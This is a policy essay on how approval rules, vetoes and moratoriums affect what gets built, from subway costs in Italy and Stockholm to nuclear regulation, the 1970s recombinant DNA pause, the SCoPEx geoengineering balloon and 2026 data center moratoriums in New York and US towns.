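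Italy offers the best evidence that law can help a country build. Bribery raised the cost of subways in Milan and Rome to around $200 million per kilometer in the 1970s. In the 1990s, after the "clean hands" prosecutions of corrupt politicians and businesspeople, Italy began requiring public, itemized prices in big contracts. If builders have to dig out more rock than expected, both sides already know the price, so they have less to fight about. Research on itemized contracts finds savings of 10 to 20 percent. Costs in both cities are now slightly lower than in the 1970s, while almost everywhere else they have risen.

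In the low-cost cities, politicians decide whether to build a line and then leave the engineering to professional civil servants, which fits Fukuyama's argument about bureaucratic autonomy. Istanbul, Milan and Stockholm have also kept building one line after another through changes of government, so their engineers stay in practice. *Breakneck* calls what they acquire "process knowledge", the know-how people gain by making things and lose when they stop. Wang applies the term mostly to factories, but process knowledge probably explains more about subways than the contrast between engineers and lawyers does.

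Officials' skill matters even where nobody can sue. Liscow cites a study of Russian procurement officers, who all work for the same authoritarian government. It estimated that raising their performance by one standard deviation would cut the prices they pay for ordinary goods by about 30 percent.

### The critics and Wang's answer

Some of Wang's critics think he misunderstands what law does for an economy. The law professors Milhaupt and Zhang argue in *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* that law is central to American capitalism because it lets investors predict how the government will treat them. They worry that fear of China is pushing the United States toward deals made outside the law, such as the 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel that the Trump administration took in 2025 without approval from Congress. They also recall that Americans in the 1980s complained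 that their country was stuck in lawsuits while Japan's best minds solved problems. The American economy went on to outperform Japan's by a wide margin. Their warning about panic is fair, but Japan's slow growth doesn't show that it was wrong to build its railways.

Others object to what Wang leaves out. The Wire argues that the Chinese state is brutal because it is a dictatorship, whatever its leaders studied, and that his metaphor distracts from class and state violence. The review is especially hostile to his regret that America no longer has figures like Robert Moses, the official who rebuilt much of New York by overriding opponents. Wu complains that admiring finished projects hides the people who built them and those who lost their homes to them, and that the book barely discusses mass surveillance or the internment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Wang does mention the camps, as well as China's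 detention of union organizers and its limits on schooling and health care for rural people who move to cities, but he gives these subjects far less space than zero-Covid.

The criticism about labor also bears on costs, since other countries should not want to copy cheap building that depends on workers who can't organize. Sweden's experience suggests that building cheaply doesn't require this. Miners there earn around $90,000 a year before tax, yet labor makes up only 23 percent of construction costs in Stockholm, compared with about half in the northeastern United States, because each worker gets more done.

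One of the skeptics Grenville surveys in *China vs America*, the economist Tyler Cowen, sees America's poor infrastructure as a minor irritation in a country where most people live happily in suburbs and drive. A country may build few subways because its voters don't much want them, which would not be a failure of state capacity.

Wang had answered part of this when he announced the book, before the reviews appeared. He wrote that America doesn't have to become China to build infrastructure, and that matching the construction costs of France, Japan or Spain would be enough. He also wants China to gain real legal protection for individuals. He says less about how to get there. Sisson (2026), in *How China Builds*, finds that he hints at the deeper consequences of each governing philosophy without working them out, and The Sling wishes he had explained how Americans could build more without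 giving up the protections that lawyers provide. Americans could probably learn more about that from French, Japanese and Spanish engineers than from Chinese ones.

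## When the power to block protects the public

If a city builds a subway line that few people use, it loses money and can decide not to build another. Other mistakes are much harder to recover from. A rule that lets many people block projects will stop good ones along with bad ones, and whether the rule is worth having depends on how much harm the bad ones would do.

### Serial and parallel approval

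Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways of organizing people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They called the structure a "hierarchy" if each member in turn must approve a project, and a "polyarchy" if one member's approval is enough. An inventor who can ask one bank after another for a loan faces a polyarchy. In both structures, the members all want the same thing, unlike Tsebelis's veto players, and disagree only because their judgment is imperfect.

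Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to groups of n members in which at least k must approve. If each member approves a project with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the group accepts it is

P(accept) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

This adds up the chances of exactly k approvals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and each of three reviewers passes a good project with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The last column shows the ratios of a bad project's harm to a good project's benefit at which each rule gives the best result.

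| Rule | Good projects admitted | Bad projects admitted | Best of the three when harm ÷ benefit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three must approve (serial)** | 72.9% | 6.4% | Above 0.84 |
| **Any two must approve** | 97.2% | 35.2% | Between 0.06 and 0.84 |
| **One approval is enough (parallel)** | 99.9% | 78.4% | Below 0.06 |

If a good project is worth b and a bad one does harm h, serial approval beats parallel approval when

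0.729b − 0.064h > 0.999b − 0.784h

which simplifies to h > 0.375b. So if the only choice is between giving everyone a veto and giving nobody one, the vetoes are worth having even when a bad project does less than half as much harm as a good one does good. But there is often a middle course. Requiring two approvals out of three beats both extremes over a wide range.

The cutoff also depends on how common bad projects are. If nine projects in ten are good, the harm has to be about 3.4 times the benefit before serial approval beats parallel approval. People who want fewer vetoes over power lines and transit usually believe most such projects are good, and if they are right, the model supports having fewer vetoes.

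It supports them much less when the possible harm is enormous. With equal numbers of good and bad projects again, if a bad one does more than about 11 times as much harm as a good one does good, even three serial reviewers let through too many bad projects, and refusing everything would be better. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, approval is worthwhile on average only with at least nine of these reviewers, and nine would reject 61 percent of the good projects. Better reviewers help more than extra ones. If each passed only 10 percent of bad projects, four would be enough, and they would reject about a third of the good ones. An agency that can tell good projects from bad ones can therefore protect the public with fewer vetoes, which is another reason to build capacity before removing vetoes.

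Among other simplifications, the model treats every reviewer as equally able and assumes that error rates stay the same under every rule, though someone who knows that two colleagues will also check a project may check it less carefully. It also leaves out the money spent on reviews. In a hierarchy, a project reaches the next reviewer only if the previous one approved it, while in a polyarchy the process stops at the first approval. With the numbers above, a hierarchy needs about 2.1 reviews per project and a polyarchy about 1.5.

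Some evidence suggests that real organizations behave this way. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a test on mutual fund data by the management scholar Felipe Csaszar. He found that when more managers had to agree on a purchase, funds made fewer bad purchases but missed more good ones.

The most important assumption is that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that correlated errors make serial approval admit more bad projects and parallel approval rescue fewer good ones. As the correlation approaches one, the results of every rule approach those of a single reviewer, who in the example admits 90 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones.

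Li and Hai also measured such correlations among 28 AI language models, which voted on whether claims, answers, programs and solutions to mathematical problems were correct. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.6 across openly available models from different families, and close to 1 across repeated runs of one model. Human agencies' errors may be more or less correlated than that. But nine officials who all rely on the developer's data could easily miss the same problem, and then most of their signatures would delay the decision without making it safer.

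### The unilateralist's curse

Parallel approval arises whenever several people can each do something alone and nobody can stop them, even if they don't belong to an organization. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to provide hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

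Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. If N people can each take a harmful step, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that somebody takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten people can each act alone, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate. With more people, that estimate is likely to be further from the truth.

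Giving every actor a veto prevents the unilateralist's curse for bad projects but creates it for good ones, since any one actor can then stop them. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays. If ten actors can each block a good project, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so wrongly, the project will be blocked about 40 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who needs ten permits.

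Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for groups in which any one member can act, or block, alone. Under this principle, each member should become less willing to do so on their own judgment. Members could pool what they know, hold a majority vote, or raise their own standard of proof. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate should each act only if the estimated benefit is larger than the typical error in their estimates. Letting an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias toward acting or blocking too often, but people would be unlikely to agree to it.

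Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably disapproved. They admit it is "not at all clear" that following their principle of conformity would have improved history. They suggest that other pressures to conform were once so strong that the unilateralist's curse partly offset them.

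*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that those pressures still exist, so a new norm of deference would only slow progress. One of its heroes is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report an attack. Because he was the one person in a chain who said no, his example supports vetoes more than it supports acting alone.

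The reply is persuasive for bad theories, which other people can reject after publication, but less so for the release of rabbits, which nobody could reverse.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a more exact reason for caution about irreversible steps. Suppose a dam has an equal chance of bringing a net gain of 100 or a net loss of 80. Building it now is worth 10 on average. A year's study would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain to 90. If the government waits and builds only in the good case, the average result is 45, which is 35 more than building now, even though building now is also worthwhile on average.

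This extra value is called quasi-option value, a concept Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974. OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that the value depends on learning something during the delay. If the year's study of the dam reveals nothing, delay only lowers the average result, from 10 to 5. Delay can also do irreversible harm. A government that puts off action on climate change may avoid spending money it can't get back, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent.

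Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add a distinction that matters for new technologies. The case for waiting is stronger when information will arrive whether or not anyone goes ahead, for example from laboratory research. But sometimes only going ahead reveals it, as when an oil company can't be sure what lies under the seabed off California until it drills. That strengthens the case for taking some action, though perhaps only a small exploratory step. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental questions are more often the kind that separate research can answer.

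A moratorium is most useful when the step it prevents is hard to undo and someone uses the delay to learn more. Nuclear power, genetic engineering and solar geoengineering are very different tests of this claim.

### Nuclear power

No American authority banned nuclear power nationwide, but many could delay a plant or raise its cost, and they often did so after construction had started. The federal regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives examples from the 1970s. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, which made agencies take environmental review seriously, affected 88 reactors in permitting, licensing or construction. The number of regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some applied to plants already under construction,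 and builders had to tear out finished work and redo it.

Local governments had blocking power too. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was essentially complete by the mid-1980s, at a cost of several billion dollars. Its federal license required evacuation planning, but Suffolk County and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to take part, and the plant never ran commercially.

American nuclear plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s, 150 to 200 months was common. Costs per kilowatt, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. The median cost of reactors under construction at the time of the accident was 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

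Pielke concludes that the cost escalation was a policy choice, since Japan and South Korea avoided anything like it. South Korea settled on one standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, and its costs fell by about 40 percent from its first reactor to its most recent. American utilities, not their regulators, chose to buy dozens of designs from four competing manufacturers.

Regulation caused a large but minority share of the rise in nuclear plant costs, according to the best attempt to separate the causes. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72 percent of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. New safety rules and poor planning each caused part of that increase. Surveyed workers were idle or unproductive for 75 percent of their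 scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing or crews got in each other's way.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attribute about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety checks and other compliance work on the site. Another 30 percent came from research and redesign, and the rest from falling performance on the construction site for other reasons. The 30 percent for compliance probably understates what regulation cost, since safety was also one motive for the redesign. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that regulators alone priced nuclear power out of the market. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, finds it hard to separate the effect of rules from that of bad management and design decisions.

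Nuclear power also suffered because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock and interest rates soared. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, nuclear power died as much from "hard macroeconomics" as from lost public support.

China's experience shows that a country can build reactors steadily and cheaply. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs in China halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as reactors in France or the United States. Liu and colleagues attribute this record mainly to Chinese-made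 parts, some of which cost half as much as imports, and to cheap state loans and stable rules. Their data come from public Chinese sources, and Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost figures from Asia are scarce.

The Chinese government, however, still has the power to refuse. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, it stopped approving new reactors for more than a year, and it has kept them away from inland sites since. According to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, the country has approved ten or more reactors a year since 2022 but missed its capacity targets in each of its last three five-year plans. Its builders benefit from getting a decision before they start and stable rules afterward.

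In hindsight, it was right to have a nuclear regulator that could refuse a license. Some of the expensive American rules were responses to real failures, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through control cables. Changing the rules halfway through construction for a small gain in safety is much harder to defend. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear power could have saved. That depends on how much coal power the unbuilt reactors would have replaced, and on regulation having been the main obstacle to building them, which is doubtful. But they are surely right that more nuclear power would have saved lives. A nuclear regulator is blamed for accidents but not for the smoke from coal plants that run in place of reactors, so it has reason to demand more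 safety than the public would want if people weighed both harms.

Recent reforms are meant to correct this. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power, and cut fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took 18 months, nine months less than first scheduled.

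Faster decisions are a clear gain if the quality of the review doesn't fall. It might, because Trump also dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, and staff who fear for their jobs may find it harder to say no. A quick license also won't prevent most of the problems seen at Vogtle in Georgia, site of the only two reactors that American builders have both started and finished this century. The pair cost about $35 billion. Pielke, citing the Department of Energy, blames incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries, faulty components and a workforce that had not built a reactor in 30 years. The second reactor went better than the first. Pielke would also make it harder for regulators to demand changes during construction. For most such changes, the NRC already has to show a substantial gain in safety, but it can waive that test for changes it considers necessary for adequate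 protection.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. Nobody knew how likely this was. Any competent laboratory could do the work, so a single overconfident team could have let such a strain escape.

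In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most, such as adding tumor-virus genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance to bacteria. They had no legal power to stop anyone. Bostrom and colleagues cite the pause as a case of researchers overcoming the unilateralist's curse by agreeing to decide together. The pause held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar approach into binding rules for everyone it funded.

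Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments of moderate risk, and some of the university's own biologists opposed it. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month moratorium on such work, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond those the National Institutes of Health (NIH) required. The council agreed in February 1977 and applied its rules to companies as well as universities, which the NIH could not do.

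The hazard turned out to be far smaller than people had feared. In the late 1970s researchers put the genes of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, inside a high-security laboratory, and found that the bacteria were much less effective at infecting mice than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, later regretted signing Berg's letter.

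The pause still looks like a good decision given what people knew in 1974, though his regret is understandable. It was short, it covered only some experiments, and scientists used the time to work out precautions. Most of the harm to research came later, from the federal rules. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on human insulin to a British military laboratory, because the rules required maximum containment for human genes. Genentech, which assembled its insulin gene from chemicals and so avoided the restriction, produced human insulin first.

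Cambridge's moratorium is easier to criticize, since federal rules were already in place and the board's recommendations ended up close to them. But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and the city later became one of the world's leading centers of biotechnology. The early rules may even have helped, because companies that moved there knew what the city would require. Cambridge asked its board a question and accepted the answer, whereas a neighbor who sues over a housing project has no duty to stop objecting when the evidence favors the project.

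### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, probably with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. It might reduce the harm from global warming fairly cheaply, but it might also change rainfall, and it would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. If a country kept it up for decades and then stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise again quickly, so even a program that anyone could switch off would be hard to abandon.

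Harvard researchers planned a small outdoor experiment called the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon about 20 kilometers up would release up to two kilograms of particles, probably chalk dust, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. The team scheduled a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing any.

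In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. Harvard's advisory committee then recommended waiting until the team had talked with people in Sweden. The flight never took place, although no regulator had refused permission and no court had ruled on it. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the project had ended.

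Two kilograms of chalk could hardly have hurt anyone, but the opponents mainly feared that research would make large-scale use more likely. This is a serious argument, since a technology with funding and experts behind it gains supporters. However, they blocked a small, reversible step to prevent large-scale use, which would be neither small nor reversible. Being able to stop a balloon in Sweden also doesn't enable anyone to stop a government that decides to cool the planet by itself.

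Bostrom and colleagues describe this danger in a case where twenty countries can each act alone, and one goes ahead after the other nineteen decide against it. Their model suggests how research could help. If the project's harm equals the typical error in each country's estimate, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one country goes ahead is 97 percent. If better research halves the errors, the chance falls to 37 percent. Real governments don't estimate independently, and some might use research to build the technology sooner, but ignorance is still a poor safeguard when any one of many actors can proceed.

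It is less clear how much scientists would have learned from SCoPEx. Computer models, laboratory work and volcanic eruptions already provide a good deal of information about particles in the stratosphere. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended outdoor releases only for observations that scientists could not get in other ways, which is close to Fisher and Hanemann's test. SCoPEx might have passed that test, because laboratories can't easily reproduce how a fresh plume mixes and clumps. It is too early to know whether cancelling it was a mistake, but the cancellation gave up some information and added very little safety.

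Meanwhile, people who asked for less permission got further. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons carrying a few grams of sulfur dioxide from Baja California, Mexico. The balloons had no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere. His company, Make Sunsets, began selling "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, but the company kept launching balloons from the United States.

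## Building and blocking data centers

A company that is refused permission to build a data center can often go somewhere else, as Make Sunsets did. Most of the approvals it needs come from towns, counties and states, and it has thousands of these to choose from.

### Who has to agree

A large data center in the United States needs separate approvals from several bodies, and each approval gives someone a chance to block or delay the project.

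| Consent | Who can refuse or delay it | How a company can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| **Zoning and building permits** | City council or county board, often after a public hearing | Choose land already zoned for industry, or another town |
| **Air permit for gas turbines and backup generators** | State or local environmental agency | Hard to avoid, but some states decide much faster than others |
| **Water supply and discharge** | Water utility and state environmental agency | Cooling systems that reuse water reduce the need |
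| **Grid connection** | Utility and regional grid operator | Generate power on site |
| **Federal environmental review** | Federal agencies, and opponents who sue | Use private land and no federal money |

States add their own rules. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, which argues against local bans, mentions community impact assessments in Illinois and an Oregon law that makes large electricity users pay their share of grid upgrades.

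Companies often replace one required approval with another. Gas turbines beside a data center avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they need an air permit. That can be a small obstacle in Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene received its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In Indiana, Amazon built a large data center for Anthropic in parallel with its air permitting, and the site had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. xAI ran turbines at its first Colossus data center in Tennessee before it had formal air permits.

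On-site power is more expensive than grid power in most places, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028. On-site power can also attract new opponents. A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data center could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco.

The other way to avoid a refusal is to build somewhere else, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues call "jurisdictional arbitrage". A company needs every approval at a given site, but it can try several sites at once and needs only one to succeed. If a project requires ten approvals, each 90 percent likely, it has only about a 35 percent chance at one site but about an 88 percent chance of succeeding in at least one of five, assuming the outcomes are independent. This helps explain how the United States can have so many veto points over data centers and still build them faster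 than almost any other country.

A data center developer refused by one town can build in another, whereas a railway must pass through particular towns. The developer loses that option if a whole state freezes permits, or if hundreds of towns refuse for the same reasons.

### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive to data center companies. The model compares the same hypothetical 100-megawatt site in Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. For each country, it combines building and running costs, taxes, twelve years of revenue, and the value of the business at the end. Revenue depends on time to power, which is the wait from approval to the first running chips.

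Their estimates range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24. These are informed judgments more than measurements. The American estimate is based on 20 projects from a public database. Projects that mainly generated their own power took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, because grid queues are getting longer and the database may favor fast projects, and then averaged the two. They are less confident in the estimates for other countries, where they found fewer examples.

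In the model, the American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. The table shows the loss from several kinds of bad news.

| Change at the American site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| **One-year delay** | About $550 million |
| **Electricity price doubles** | $441 million |
| **Typical state tax breaks end** | $338 million |
| **Three-month delay** | $178 million |
| **Moderate tariffs on servers** | $172 million |

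At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month, so one might expect a lost year to cost well over $2 billion. But the delay mostly postpones the revenue instead of destroying it. The model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year, and moving $10 billion back by a year at that rate loses

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion

which is very close to the model's answer. The calculation leaves out what a company may lose if a competitor trains a better model in the meantime. For the leading AI developers, that could matter more than the rent on the chips.

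A one-year moratorium therefore costs the developer of a 100-megawatt site about $550 million, or $5.5 million per megawatt, but only if the site is otherwise ready to go and the developer has no better option than to wait. If the developer is waiting two years for a transformer anyway, a pause in permits during the first year may cost nothing. If it could move to another town and lose only three months, the moratorium costs it about $178 million plus the expense of moving. The option to move also limits what the first town can demand for letting the project in.

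The model's timelines leave out land permitting and early planning, which are often private and hard to compare across countries. Towns have the most power at this stage. If a county board refused for two years to rezone a field, the American estimate of 24 months would not include that delay. The estimate for India also excludes this stage, and the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt data center. The American figure shows how fast companies build once they have found a willing place, but gives little indication of how hard such places are to find.

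### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centers. According to *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, a note by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the state's environmental department must set aside most permit applications that were incomplete on that date if the data center could use 50 megawatts or more. Meanwhile, another department studies how such data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

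The order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It does not affect local permits, so a town can still approve a project, but that will not be enough if the project also needs a state permit.

Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. The pause lasts until the study is complete. This ties the delay to learning something, which is the best reason for a delay, but it also means a slow or understaffed department can prolong the pause without anyone deciding to.

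Delaying New York's proposed data centers for a year would cost less than the state's grid queue suggests. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were in the queue in May. At $5.5 million per megawatt, a year's delay to all of them would cost about $66 billion. But developers often file speculative requests, or the same request in several places, and people in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of requests are dropped when developers have to pay. Excluding those requests lowers the estimate to about $22 billion. The cost would be lower still because many of the remaining projects would have spent the year waiting for power anyway. New York also had few data centers to begin with, as Izaguirre noted in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (2026).

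The state legislature had already passed a broader bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, in early June. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* describes the bill.

| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest site paused** | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| **Length of pause** | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
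| **Main exceptions** | Complete applications, local permits, certain uses such as medical care | Projects under construction, permit renewals, approvals from other agencies |
| **Paying for the grid** | A working group and a possible fund | Large data centers pay all the costs they cause |
| **Renewable power** | No requirement | 33 percent from 2030, rising to 90 percent from 2040 |
| **Benefits for host communities** | Guidance for towns that negotiate | Compulsory programs set by formula |

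The bill also requires an environmental report within 18 months, so its one-year pause could end six months before the report arrives. The executive order avoids that mistake. The bill's lasting rules would probably affect developers more than the pause would, since a company can wait out the pause but would have to pay for grid upgrades at every new site.

*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that Hochul's staff told Axios she used an order to move as quickly as possible while she kept negotiating with the legislature. Her order took effect the day she signed it. The bill had passed both chambers almost six weeks earlier but was still on its way to her desk on December 2, as Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026). New York's governor has ten days to act once a bill arrives, but her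 office can ask the legislature to deliver it later, which lets her delay a bill for months without vetoing it.

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Beveridge & Diamond also mention a Texas moratorium dated August 3, pending a state audit. A long pause in Texas would matter far more than New York's, because the American estimate of 24 months assumes companies can build in places like Texas.

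### Local moratoriums and ballots

Towns and counties adopted more than 300 data center bans and moratoriums between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026, according to Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026). By October, Scripps News counted nearly 500. If the two counts are comparable, the total rose by more than half in a little over three months. The restrictions were concentrated in the Midwest and South, regions not known for environmental activism.

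Many pauses are short, and local governments often use them to write rules. In August, Marshalltown, Iowa, stopped taking applications for four months while it drafted zoning standards. Its council debated the standards for more than three hours in November and sent part of the package back to the planning commission. Memphis, the home of Colossus, rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5. Edmond, Oklahoma, has paused for longer. Its council voted unanimously on November 9 to extend an existing pause until June 30, 2027.

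Voters have been more one-sided than councils, choosing tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by early November. Greenwood, citing the elections website Ballotpedia, puts the year's total at 50 or more, in 13 states. Some of these votes imposed restrictions, and others rejected proposals that would have encouraged development. Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so the results don't prove that almost every American town would vote the same way. But campaigns backed by an industry this rich would normally win more than one of 47 measures.

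*Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton 2026) finds that metropolitan areas have adopted most of the bans, while more new facilities are going to rural areas. Companies may be avoiding opposition or looking for cheap land and power. Either way, the number of bans overstates their effect on construction.

Counts of blocked projects can also exaggerate the effect of local opposition. GlobeSt's *Community Resistance Drives New Data Center Legislation* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That total includes the full value of projects held up for only a few months, although Carnegie estimates that even a year's delay destroys only about 5.5 percent of a site's value. SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to hold up 2.3 gigawatts, and a year's delay to that capacity would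 cost roughly $13 billion. This cost is real but not crippling, given that America's biggest technology companies planned to spend some $670 billion on computing in 2026. It does, however, exclude abandoned projects.

### Washington on both sides

The Trump administration wants data centers built quickly, but it has limited power over where they go. Its faster federal procedures apply only to sites above 100 megawatts, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, while some state bills cover sites as small as 10 megawatts. More importantly, faster federal permitting does little for projects that don't need a federal permit. The permitting law that Trump signed in December 2026 may help data centers mainly by speeding up the power lines and pipelines that supply them.

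Republicans in Congress disagree about what to do next. In March the House Judiciary Committee was due to consider a bill by Michael Baumgartner of Washington State that would limit legal challenges to data center permits. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers" (2026) reported that the committee postponed it at the last minute.

Other Republicans want to protect towns' authority over data centers. In June Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Local Control Protection Act* (2026), which would make developers sign binding agreements with host communities or lose federal tax incentives. It would also restrict companies' right to sue a town that rejects them, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). That right is a check on local power, so the bill would strengthen towns'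 vetoes by weakening companies' ability to challenge them. In August a draft by Tom Barrett of Michigan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), went further. It would forbid federal agencies from overriding state or local decisions about data centers on non-federal land, or from requiring states to give up that authority in exchange for federal money. All these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

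Congress could instead take the decision away from localities. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that works for the energy industry, points to fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal preemption. Its lawyer Scott Segal told Bloomberg Law that the outcome would never be "that we don't build data centers", because they are too important. Congress long ago gave a federal commission the power to approve interstate gas pipeline routes over local objections. The case for preemption is stronger for pipelines, because one county's refusal can block an entire route, while a data center can usually be built in the next county.

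The administration has not gone that far. It has asked Congress to override state AI laws, but its plan exempts state laws on data center infrastructure and permits, according to 930 AM The Answer's *Texas Republicans at odds with Trump AI expansion goals into rural areas*. With local votes so one-sided, few members of Congress will want to override them.

### Vetoes and shortages

Objectors can delay a data center, but so can a shortage of equipment. The simplest test is to ask whether the chips would start running sooner if every objector agreed today. They would not if the developer lacks turbines, transformers or the chips themselves.

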